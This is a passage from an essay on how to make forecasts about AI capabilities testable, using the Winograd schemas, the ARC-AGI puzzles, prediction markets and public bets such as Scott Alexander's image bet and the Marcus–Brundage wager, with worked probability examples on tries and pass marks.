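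This condition proved hard to meet. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that other researchers found 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection solvable from simple word associations. One is about a man who has sold his house, bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. In 2021, Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". Kocijan and his co-authors now consider such counts far too simple a measure of what a system can pick up from text. An LLM learns much subtler regularities than how often two words appear on the same page.

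Good schemas were also slow to write. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, wrote about three an hour. A hundred sentences are plenty for telling 50% accuracy from the roughly 95% that people score, though critics complained that the collection was too small. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would almost never get only half of them right. A hundred sentences are much less adequate as a sample of everything that people call common sense.

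### The two-year prediction held

The panellist had said that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years. Checking this prediction requires the date of the panel, which Yudkowsky doesn't give. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, where he works, announced his essay as new, and in the essay he imagines the panellist getting nervous "with one year left to go". That puts the deadline around the end of 2018. If the conference was the one at Asilomar, the deadline was 7 January 2019, because the Future of Life Institute's *BAI 2017* lists the session on human-level AI for 7 January 2017.

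| Date | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The only official contest, with 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from books | 58% |
| Early 2017 | A paper that Yudkowsky mentions | Up to 70% |
| 2018 | WNLI, a benchmark that rewords schemas as questions about whether one sentence implies another | No better than always giving the commoner answer |
| February 2019 | Winograd schemas, by OpenAI's GPT-2 | About 71%, against 63% for earlier language models |
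| May 2019 | The standard 273 sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The standard 273 sentences | 90.1% |

No system had reached 80% by either date. The first score above 80% came in June 2019, about five months after the later deadline, and no system passed 80% on the standard sentences until November. The prediction was therefore correct, though a three-year version would have been wrong by a wide margin. At the deadline, there was little reason to expect such fast progress, because no system had improved on the 70% reached in early 2017. Ten months later, the best system was close to human accuracy.

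### What the designers concluded

Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped Levesque develop the test, and both co-wrote the 2022 paper. They had assumed that a system with enough knowledge to solve the schemas would also know a great deal more. They now say they were wrong, and that a system can solve Winograd schemas without being good at common-sense reasoning in general.

Others had warned them of this at the start. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that very smart engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, remarked that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

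Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of LLMs, co-wrote the paper, and he and his co-authors would naturally like to believe that the machines did well without understanding the sentences. But they also cite experimental evidence from Elazar and colleagues, who attributed much of the apparent progress to lax scoring, clues left in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from training text. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the language models' scores fell significantly. One correction gives credit only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%.

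The panellist's forecast doesn't depend on any of this, because it was about a score. But the designers also claimed that the score would measure common sense, and that claim is now weaker.

### A puzzle without words

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to remove the need for all but the most basic knowledge. He argued in 2019 that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce the skill with enough training data or built-in rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new instead. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids and no words, and each puzzle has its own rule. Solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a number, or inside and outside, which people acquire as small children.

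Here is an invented puzzle of this kind, in which G is a green cell, Y a yellow one and a dot a black one:

```
Example 1
. . . . .         . . . . .
. G G G .         . G G G .
. G . G .   -->   . G Y G .
. G G G .         . G G G .
. . . . .         . . . . .
```

Example 2
G G G . G G G         G G G . G G G
G . . . G . G   -->   G . . . G Y G
G G G . G G G         G G G . G G G

Test
. . . . . . . .
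G G G G . G . G
G . . G . G . G   -->   ?
G G G G . G G G
```

After the first example, the rule could be to put yellow in the middle of the grid, in the middle of each green shape, or in any black area that green completely surrounds. The second example rules out the first two, because the middle of the grid stays black, and so does the middle of the left-hand shape, which has a gap in its side. So in the test grid, the two cells inside the box on the left turn yellow and the open shape on the right doesn't change. The solver has to produce the whole grid with every cell correct.

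Most people solve the puzzle in seconds without noticing that they have considered and rejected two rules. Memorising the answers to other puzzles helps a program little, because the next one will have a different rule. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules, often several that interact. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it.

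### Scores and costs

| Version | People | Early AI score | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 98% for a panel, at about $17 a puzzle | 0% | 88% at about $4,500 a puzzle (December 2024); 90.5% at about $12 (December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 100% for a panel and about 60% for the average tester, at about $17 a puzzle | Below 5% | 24% at $0.20 a puzzle (November 2025); 75% at under $8 (December 2025, public puzzles); 91.25% (December 2026) |
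| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 100% for a panel, at about $18 a game | Below 1% | 99.9% at $18,817 for the whole test, or 62.7% at $26,098 with less memory (September 2026) |

LLMs did poorly on the first version for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. Then an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 88%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark and an annual contest, wrote in ARC Prize (2025) that the puzzles had shown exactly when such reasoning systems arrived. The claim is reasonable, since GPT-4o could already do many things that looked far more impressive than solving these puzzles.

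*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest, which limits computing power, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. Without that limit, the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles within two months by adding its own software to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A year later, four teams in the contest passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen led with 91.25% on puzzles that nobody outside the foundation had seen.

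These teams did not need the strongest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using a compressed open model on four modest graphics processors, without internet access. Several copies of the model each write, run, and correct a program meant to turn the example inputs into the example outputs, and another copy inspects their solutions. Frieder credits the score to many small design choices, none decisive on its own.

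A much simpler approach also solves some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network, which searches for the shortest program that fits the examples. It solved only 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but at $0.000035 each. A skeptic who had bet that AI couldn't solve one of these solved puzzles because "LLMs can't reason" would have picked a puzzle that a good search procedure can solve without an LLM.

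On ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. In July, a commentator in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still called the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's best model scandalous. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, got the scores in the table in early September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that these scores differ because of the harness, the software around the model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, and the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. By December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with that kind of harness and 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

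A perfect score requires finishing the games in about as few actions as people need. The foundation first compared each system with the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this was unfair because, in at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that might rule out the shortest route, so the second-best player's count partly reflected luck. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which is easier to match. With its memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

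Before the launch, the foundation's staff thought that AI might finish the games but would need far more exploration than people do. In September they acknowledged that this was wrong for the leading models. Their forecast still deserves some credit, because it was about a quantity that they then measured and published.

People still complete the games for much less money than AI does. The testers received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or roughly $18 per completed game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid people to complete about a thousand games, many more than the test contains. A skeptic who had predicted that AI would not match people *at the same price* would still have been right in September.

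### When an empty search counts

The 2017 panellist made a fixed-task prediction. Benchmark designers usually make a some-task prediction instead, because they believe there is *some* task that people find easy and AI can't do.

A skeptic who makes a fixed-task prediction predicts that AI fails at one named task. A skeptic who makes a some-task prediction predicts that AI fails at one or more of the tasks ordinary people find easy, and anyone who denies this must claim that AI succeeds at all of them. One success at the named task refutes the fixed-task prediction, whereas one failure at any easy task proves the some-task prediction. Nobody can try every easy task, so the only evidence against the some-task prediction is a search for failures that finds none. That evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a failure if there was one.

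Suppose testers draw 300 easy tasks at random and AI gets all of them right. If it failed at 1% of easy tasks, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the failure rate is probably below 1%. But if it failed at 0.1% of them, the chance would be about 74%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that failures are rare, but not that there are none. A tester who knows where models tend to go wrong would find rare failures much faster by choosing tasks than by drawing them at random.

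Skeptics who predict that AI will fail at some task people find easy can still make the prediction testable by limiting the search for such a task. They have to say in advance who will look, for how long, which tasks count as easy and how many failures are enough. The prediction is then false if those people haven't found enough failures by the deadline.

The same logic applies to optimistic claims about all tasks. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, predicted that before 2026 AI models would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, tested this prediction with a limited search for counterexamples. The market's creator invited users to submit counterexamples in January 2026 and judged them personally, treating the users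 as typical office workers unless they had some unusual skill. The market resolved NO on 17 January. One good counterexample was enough for that, so the outcome is little evidence of how many ten-minute tasks AI could do by then.

### When nobody can write such a task

Chollet's criterion for AGI reverses a some-task prediction. In December 2024, after o3 did well on the first set of puzzles, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Nobody can observe that impossibility directly, so the evidence for it would have to come from people repeatedly trying and failing to create such tasks.

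The ARC Prize Foundation comes close to running this search. It has a skilled staff, money and hundreds of human testers, and each new version comes from one round of searching. AI took five years to reach 88% on ARC-AGI-1, nine months to reach 75% on the public part of ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. If Chollet is right about what to look for, we should see something like this as AGI approaches, with each set taking more work to design and lasting a shorter time. But the sets are also lasting less time partly because of fame and prize money. Thousands of teams entered the 2026 contest, while hardly anyone worked on the first version in its early years.

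People sometimes object that the designers choose puzzles because current models fail at them. This isn't a problem for Chollet's purpose, since he needs only to show that some tasks are easy for people and hard for machines. But puzzles chosen this way aren't a representative sample of easy tasks, so a score near zero at launch doesn't measure the share of easy tasks in general that AI can't do.

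"Easy for ordinary people" needs a definition too. Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two testers, so the panel scores 100%, but the average tester solved only about 60%. A system that scores 75% beats the average tester but still fails puzzles that some ordinary people can solve. Whether the gap between people and AI has closed therefore depends on whether AI has to match a typical person or the whole panel.

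This question is more pressing for the next version, ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in early 2027 and that it will require people and machines to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. TsviBT would say that children constantly come up with new ideas. But if most adults find the tasks hard, a poor AI score will not bear on Chollet's criterion, even if it is interesting for other reasons. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It maintained this in September, pointing out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

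### Counterexamples in under an hour

In Marcus's view, AI beat the Winograd schemas without acquiring common sense, and he now makes a prediction that success on a fixed list of tasks can't refute. In the summer of 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander declared that he had won a bet that AI would be able to draw certain pictures from written descriptions. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts.

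He supported this with new descriptions of his own. One described five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. OpenAI's GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. In one picture the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus says he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures that a teenager could spot. He predicts that such failures will still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027, because he thinks LLMs have built-in limits.

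Given his theory, Marcus was sensible to choose a some-task prediction. If developers can fix any published example without fixing the cause, no single picture is a fair test of whether the cause has been fixed. But an unlimited search would make his prediction almost impossible to lose, since somebody will always find a picture with the wrong number of fingers. The word "easy" gives the prediction its content, and his account suggests how to define it. At the end of 2027, somebody with no special training could get one hour to write new descriptions, and the system could get four attempts at each. Marcus would win if the system failed all four attempts on at least six descriptions, as judged by people who had seen only the descriptions and the pictures.

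Those terms are stricter than his wording, because he reports four straight failures for only one of his examples. Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as the system. By 2027 an image generator may check its own drawing and correct it, or write a program that places each leg exactly. If such a system passes, AI can draw five-legged dogs on request, but Marcus could still say that the LLM inside it has the limitation he described. His stated reason suggests he means the LLM, but the people who find counterexamples will be using the whole product, so he should decide beforehand which one he means.

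Marcus also writes that finding counterexamples will be *much harder* once AGI is here, while Chollet says it will be *impossible*. Marcus's weaker claim is easier to use because the time it takes to find a failure can be measured every year. If an amateur needs twenty minutes in 2025, a day in 2026 and a month in 2027, failures have become harder to find even though the search still succeeds.

### A market on any simple text task

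Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* is a market on whether, by the end of 2026, people will still know of a simple text-based task that most humans can do and top LLMs can't. In September 2025, traders put the chance at 64%. An earlier market with the same terms for the end of 2024, *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, once stood at 95%.

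The creator defined what counts as a task more carefully than most. A task must test reasoning, need only pen and paper, and take less than 15 minutes to understand. As a guide, most literate people between 12 and 70 should be able to do it after an hour's training with an expert. Tasks that need specialist knowledge or a human sense, such as feeling which of two stones is warmer, don't count. The LLM gets the best prompt anyone can find, but no internet access or tool for running code. The LLM must also be available to at least tens of thousands of people.

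Even so, users soon found unclear cases. One asked whether it would count if an LLM gave away a password it had been told to keep secret. The creator said no, because that tests gullibility and most people would give up the password for $10,000. Another user pointed out that ChatGPT had just counted two *s*'s in "Blessings", which has three. A single error like this would resolve the market YES if every available LLM made it.

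The rules for settling the market have a more serious gap, because they don't cover every outcome. The market resolves YES if there is at least one known task that most people can solve and no LLM can. It resolves NO when it becomes clear that at least one LLM can solve every task that most people can. Suppose that one company's model fails only at counting letters and another's fails only at a kind of grid puzzle. There is an LLM that can do each task, so the answer isn't YES, but no single LLM can do them all, so it isn't NO. The year is likely to end this way, since several strong models are on sale and each has its own weak spots.

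The conditions for NO are also open-ended. Nobody is responsible for looking for tasks, and the creator doesn't say how long a search must last before success at everything "becomes clear". The creator of the white-collar market avoided both problems by allowing a month for submissions and acting as judge. This market's creator could make the two results exact opposites by naming one LLM in advance, giving users until 31 December to submit tasks, and resolving NO if that LLM can do every task that a group of ordinary people can.

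## Turning a claim into a bet that can be settled

The wording of the market on simple text tasks has gaps. To make a claim checkable, the wording has to specify the exact task, the system that may attempt it, the number of tries, the pass mark, the deadline and the judge. Scott Alexander's bet about AI pictures specified all of these in advance, but people still argued about whether he had won, and the terms tested a weaker claim than the one originally in dispute.

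### Five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI had just released the image generator DALL-E 2. When Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the shapes and colours but mixed up their positions. He expected a few months of research to fix most such errors. Vitor, a commenter on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thought DALL-E 2 made them because it lacked an internal model of the world. He wrote that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet on it. Alexander proposed the terms, which he reprinted on the blog three years later in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

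| What the terms must fix | What Alexander and Vitor agreed |
|---|---|
| Task | Draw five scenes from written descriptions |
| System | The best image generator of the day, chosen by Alexander, if either of them could get access to it |
| Tries | Ten images for each description |
| Pass mark | At least one image "correct in every particular" for three of the five descriptions |
| Deadline | 1 June 2025 |
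| Judge | The pseudonymous writer Gwern, if the two disagreed |

The loser would pay $100. (Surge AI, a company whose staff later graded some of the images, gives the stake as $3,000, but Alexander was a party to the bet and is more likely to be right.)

Most of the descriptions test whether the system assigns a detail to the right subject. DALL-E 2 tended to combine the pieces in the most usual way, so it put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. The table shows which descriptions passed in each round and who scored them.

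| Scene | June 2022, DALL-E 2 (Alexander) | Sept 2022, Imagen (Alexander) | Sept 2022, Imagen (Surge AI) | Jan 2024, DALL-E 3 (Surge AI) | Dec 2024, Imagen 3 (Alexander) | June 2025, GPT-4o (Alexander, Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
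| Digital art: child in a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

### The bell, the farmer and the orange ball

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had announced Imagen in May, before he made the bet, but had not opened it to the public. He needed three months to persuade someone there to run his descriptions through it. A bet about the future can therefore be decided by a system that already exists, if neither side has been able to try it. Because the two sides had agreed about access, they did not have to argue over whether an unreleased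 model counted.

Imagen would not generate images of people, so Alexander replaced every person with a robot. He and Vitor agreed to the change, but it altered the task. Alexander counted the farmer as correct because the robot had a little hat, and because he thought the model would have drawn a proper farmer if he had asked for a human one.

Readers objected to Alexander's scoring, and Surge AI asked ten of its graders to judge the images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because some doubted that the globe at its rear was a bell or was attached to the llama, or that the robot riding the llama was young enough to be a child. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. They also did not think the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. They saw no lipstick on the fox, although Surge AI acknowledged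 that Alexander might have had sharper copies.

Nobody had said how many graders had to approve an image. Surge AI counted only the cat as a clear success and called the llama arguable. But Alexander needed three passes, so he would have been one short even if the llama had counted. He accepted the verdict and agreed to wait.

The terms also didn't specify whether an early pass was enough. They described a test *on* 1 June 2025, but Alexander and Surge AI both treated the bet as being about what AI could do *by* then. The second reading gives the optimist another chance with every new model, instead of a single chance on one day. This makes little difference if systems improve steadily and pass reliably, but it matters more when a pass may be luck.

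Forecasters had to predict how the judge would rule as well as what the technology could do. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether some model would satisfy Edwin Chen of Surge AI during 2023. The community put the chance at 90%, but Chen's team found only two passes. In one DALL-E 3 picture, the fox had lipstick, but the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox.

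By Alexander's own estimate, Imagen 3 reached the pass mark in December 2024. He couldn't get hold of Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet run to its end. GPT-4o then drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. A stricter judge might have refused, as the graders did in 2022, but Alexander would still have had four passes. (What the win showed about machine understanding is a separate dispute.)

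### What ten tries do to a claim

Suppose each image is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. All ten images for a description are then wrong with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so the description passes with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Alexander wins if at least three of the five descriptions pass, which has probability 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

| Chance that one image is correct | Chance that a description passes | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of winning with one try per description |
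|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Vitor would lose the bet almost a third of the time if the system got one image in twenty right, and almost certainly if it got one in five right. The odds are even when *p* is about 6.7%, or one correct image in fifteen. Vitor had claimed that the system couldn't work out which detail belongs to which object, and few people would say that a system with that success rate had learned to do this.

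Alexander chose ten because DALL-E 2 produced ten images per request. Ten is a reasonable number for testing whether someone who wants a picture can get one, since a person can glance at ten images and keep the best. But this relies on the person to check the images against the description. To test whether the system itself gets the relations right, Vitor could have asked for eight correct images out of ten, which a system with a 20% success rate would almost never produce.

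In practice, a model's attempts at the same description are not independent, because a model that misreads it may misread it the same way every time. Ten tries are then hardly better than one. Imagen's results partly fit this pattern, since at least seven graders approved each of three cat pictures, while no raven picture came close. Extra tries help most when a system places details more or less at random. Alexander came to think that the earlier models had been "getting some of them right by coincidence".

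GPT-4o did much better than the bet required. A system with a 50% chance of getting each image right would get all five right on the first attempt only 3% of the time, and a system with a 55% chance would do so only about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o could draw these five scenes fairly reliably, though barely meeting the bet's terms would not have been.

A bet can also give one side extra tries without anyone noticing. In September 2022 Alexander tested another Google model, PARTI, which by his count got two descriptions right within ten images and a third on the eleventh. He scored it 2 out of 5, as the terms required. But he had run four models and needed only one to pass. If four independent systems each have a 32% chance of winning, there is a 79% chance that at least one wins. The terms let Alexander choose the model, and Vitor could have asked him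 to choose it before seeing any pictures.

### Eight out of ten

People often bet on several tasks at once, so that the result doesn't depend on an oddity of one. They then have to agree on how many of the tasks AI must do, and that number can matter more than any single task. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet on ten tasks that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI and expects rapid progress. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks.

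They left out tasks that need a robot. They expect ordinary adults to manage four of the remaining ten tasks and experts another two, while the other four would stretch the most capable people alive. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number solved by September 2026 at "approximately zero". He is judging his own bet, and others have been more generous about particular tasks. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought AI could perhaps already pass the reading task at the end of 2025. In August, *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reported that AI had finished two Pokémon games, but still described AI agents' writing as poor.

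| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists, motives and jokes | Unsolved, according to Marcus |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Perhaps solved, according to Taylor |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious inventions | Unsolved, according to Marcus |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Arguable: Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and GPT-6 Astra finished the ARC-AGI-3 games |
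| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unsolved, according to Marcus |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unsolved, according to Marcus |
| Write Pulitzer-level books with little or no human help | Unsolved, according to Marcus |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | Unsolved, according to Marcus |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human help | The Riemann hypothesis proof had extensive human help |
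| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Close, but the agreed test is strict |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much the bet's wording matters. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He also said that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. The bet requires "little or no human involvement", so AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis without earning Brundage a point.

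The proof is more relevant to the last task. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. In the bet, AI must translate proofs that people have published in ordinary prose into such a language. After a mathematician complained about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to papers that rely on results already in the formal libraries, or within reach of them after a little more reading. AI passes if it translates twenty out of twenty papers from different areas.

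Requiring twenty successes out of twenty makes a task harder to pass, whereas requiring one out of ten makes it easier. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would get all twenty right only 36% of the time, and it would need a success rate of about 96.6% for an even chance of that. Most of the other tasks don't specify a number of tries. One reader pointed out that a single legal brief without an invented case might be a fluke.

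Marcus and Brundage leave such questions to a panel of judges with wide discretion. The panel may accept a task that no AI has done, if one could have done it with about a million dollars' worth of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This protects Brundage from losing because no company wanted to sell AI-written obituaries, for example, but the judges may have to guess whether an AI would have succeeded.

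Stricter rules would make the outcome easier to predict but could give the money to the wrong person. Traders on prediction markets have a rude word for someone who foresaw events correctly but lost on a technicality, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Discretion makes sense for "Pulitzer-level", which nobody knows how to define, but for the legal briefs Marcus and Brundage could have specified how many the system must write and how many may contain an invented case.

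### Which task decides a bundle

Three of the ten tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. If AI fails at those three, Marcus wins even if it completes the other seven. A reader of the bet said that success at any of the three would show substantially more than AGI, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

Brundage's chance of winning depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the seven other tasks and a 20% chance of completing each of these three, and that the outcomes are independent. It would then complete 6.9 tasks on average, and Brundage's chance of winning would be 27% with a pass mark of eight, 67% with seven and 91% with six.

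Brundage also risked $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needed a 91% chance of success to break even. On these invented figures, he should have asked for a pass mark of six. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. But Metaculus users were 99% sure that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel reliably before 2030, so they evidently didn't think all the tasks were out of reach.

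The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because the bet favors him if he puts AI's chance of success anywhere below 91%. He and Brundage warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Each has also promised to donate his own stake whatever happens, so the loser loses only the choice of charity.

Two other bettors put the pass mark near the opposite end. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later criticised Yudkowsky for making no testable predictions, were themselves on the skeptical side in April 2022. They were answering a post that gave a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from being extremely dangerous. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026:

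- A score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.
- A training run for a single model that used over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices.
- A score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A score above 80% on the competition-level programming problems in APPS, with one answer to each.
- A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
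- A robot that washes dishes, unloads them and stacks them in a cabinet without breaking any, at nearly human speed.
- A Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They defined these carefully. The robot's error rate had to be below 1%, it could take at most 20% longer than a person, and a video counted only if it came with failure rates. In a dispute, they would ask the lead author of the work whether the robot qualified. The 2017 panellist who named the dishwasher had specified no such terms.

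Two people took the bet. Barnett thought by November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, two years before the deadline. Both conceded because they expected to lose, as nobody had yet shown that two of the milestones had been reached. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning.

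In his retrospective, Barnett wrote that he had underestimated how fast AI would progress and had not looked closely at the milestones. Scores on MMLU were already rising fast enough to pass 80% in time, and spending on training runs was growing fast enough to reach the target. When he finally downloaded MATH, he found that about 80% of the problems needed only routine calculation. The earlier best score of 6.9% had made the test look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. Incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS. He had also set the Tesla standard without realising that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The dishes were the only item he still thought he and Besiroglu had been basically right about.

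The pass mark meant that these errors could easily lose the bet. Suppose a skeptic gives each of seven independent milestones a 30% chance. The skeptic wins if no more than one happens, and the chance of that is 0.7⁷ + 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or about 33%. Even if these estimates are correct, the skeptic loses about two times in three. To have a better than even chance of winning, the skeptic would need each milestone's probability to be below about 23%.

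AI milestones tend to arrive together because the same model improvements help with several of them, and this favours the skeptic. In the extreme case, where either all seven happen or none does, the skeptic wins 70% of the time. The skeptic's actual chance of winning such a bundle is between 33% and 70%, and anyone who offers one should estimate where in that range it falls.

If the tasks in a bundle are ranked by how soon AI does them, the task whose rank matches the pass mark decides the bet. For Barnett and Besiroglu it was the second of seven, so two easy items were enough to lose them the bet, however hard the dishes task was. For Marcus and Brundage it is the eighth of ten, which is likely to be a prize-winning book, screenplay or discovery. A skeptic who bets that hardly anything on a list will happen should therefore keep the list short and check its easiest items first, while an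 optimist who bets on nearly everything should also keep it short but start with the hardest.

### What a refusal to bet means

Barnett was surprised that so few people had accepted terms that turned out to be so favourable to them. Some had good reasons to decline. The post he was answering put the probability of dangerous AI within a few years at over 30%, and somebody who believed exactly that could sensibly refuse a bet at even odds. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a version for 2030 in which the other side risked $3,000 to win $1,000, and so needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. They answered this objection by saying that their milestones fell well short of AGI, so anybody who took imminent AGI seriously should find them much more likely than 30%. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the probability was as high as 75%.

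Other readers pointed out that winning money is no use to someone who expects a catastrophe before the bet pays out. To solve this, the skeptic can pay at once, and the other side can repay a larger sum if the catastrophe has not happened by the deadline.

Besiroglu has since bet on the optimistic side. In March 2025 he staked $250 against the mathematician Daniel Litt's $750 that AI would, by 2030, write number theory papers as good as those in a leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*. Litt was to judge the papers. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced a set of new results, although he thought that AI had not quite met the terms yet. Letting one bettor judge is normally a poor arrangement, but it can work if the other trusts them to rule against themselves. Few skeptics could count on finding an optimist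 who would agree to it.

### Mistakes no five-year-old would make

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) predicts that at the end of 2027 LLMs will still "make basic mistakes a 5-year-old would never make". Lunt, a programmer, thinks LLMs are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but very poor at the unconscious search that produces new ideas, and that their design will keep them that way. His prediction has a deadline, but it doesn't specify which LLM counts, what kind of question is fair, how often the mistakes must happen or who decides.

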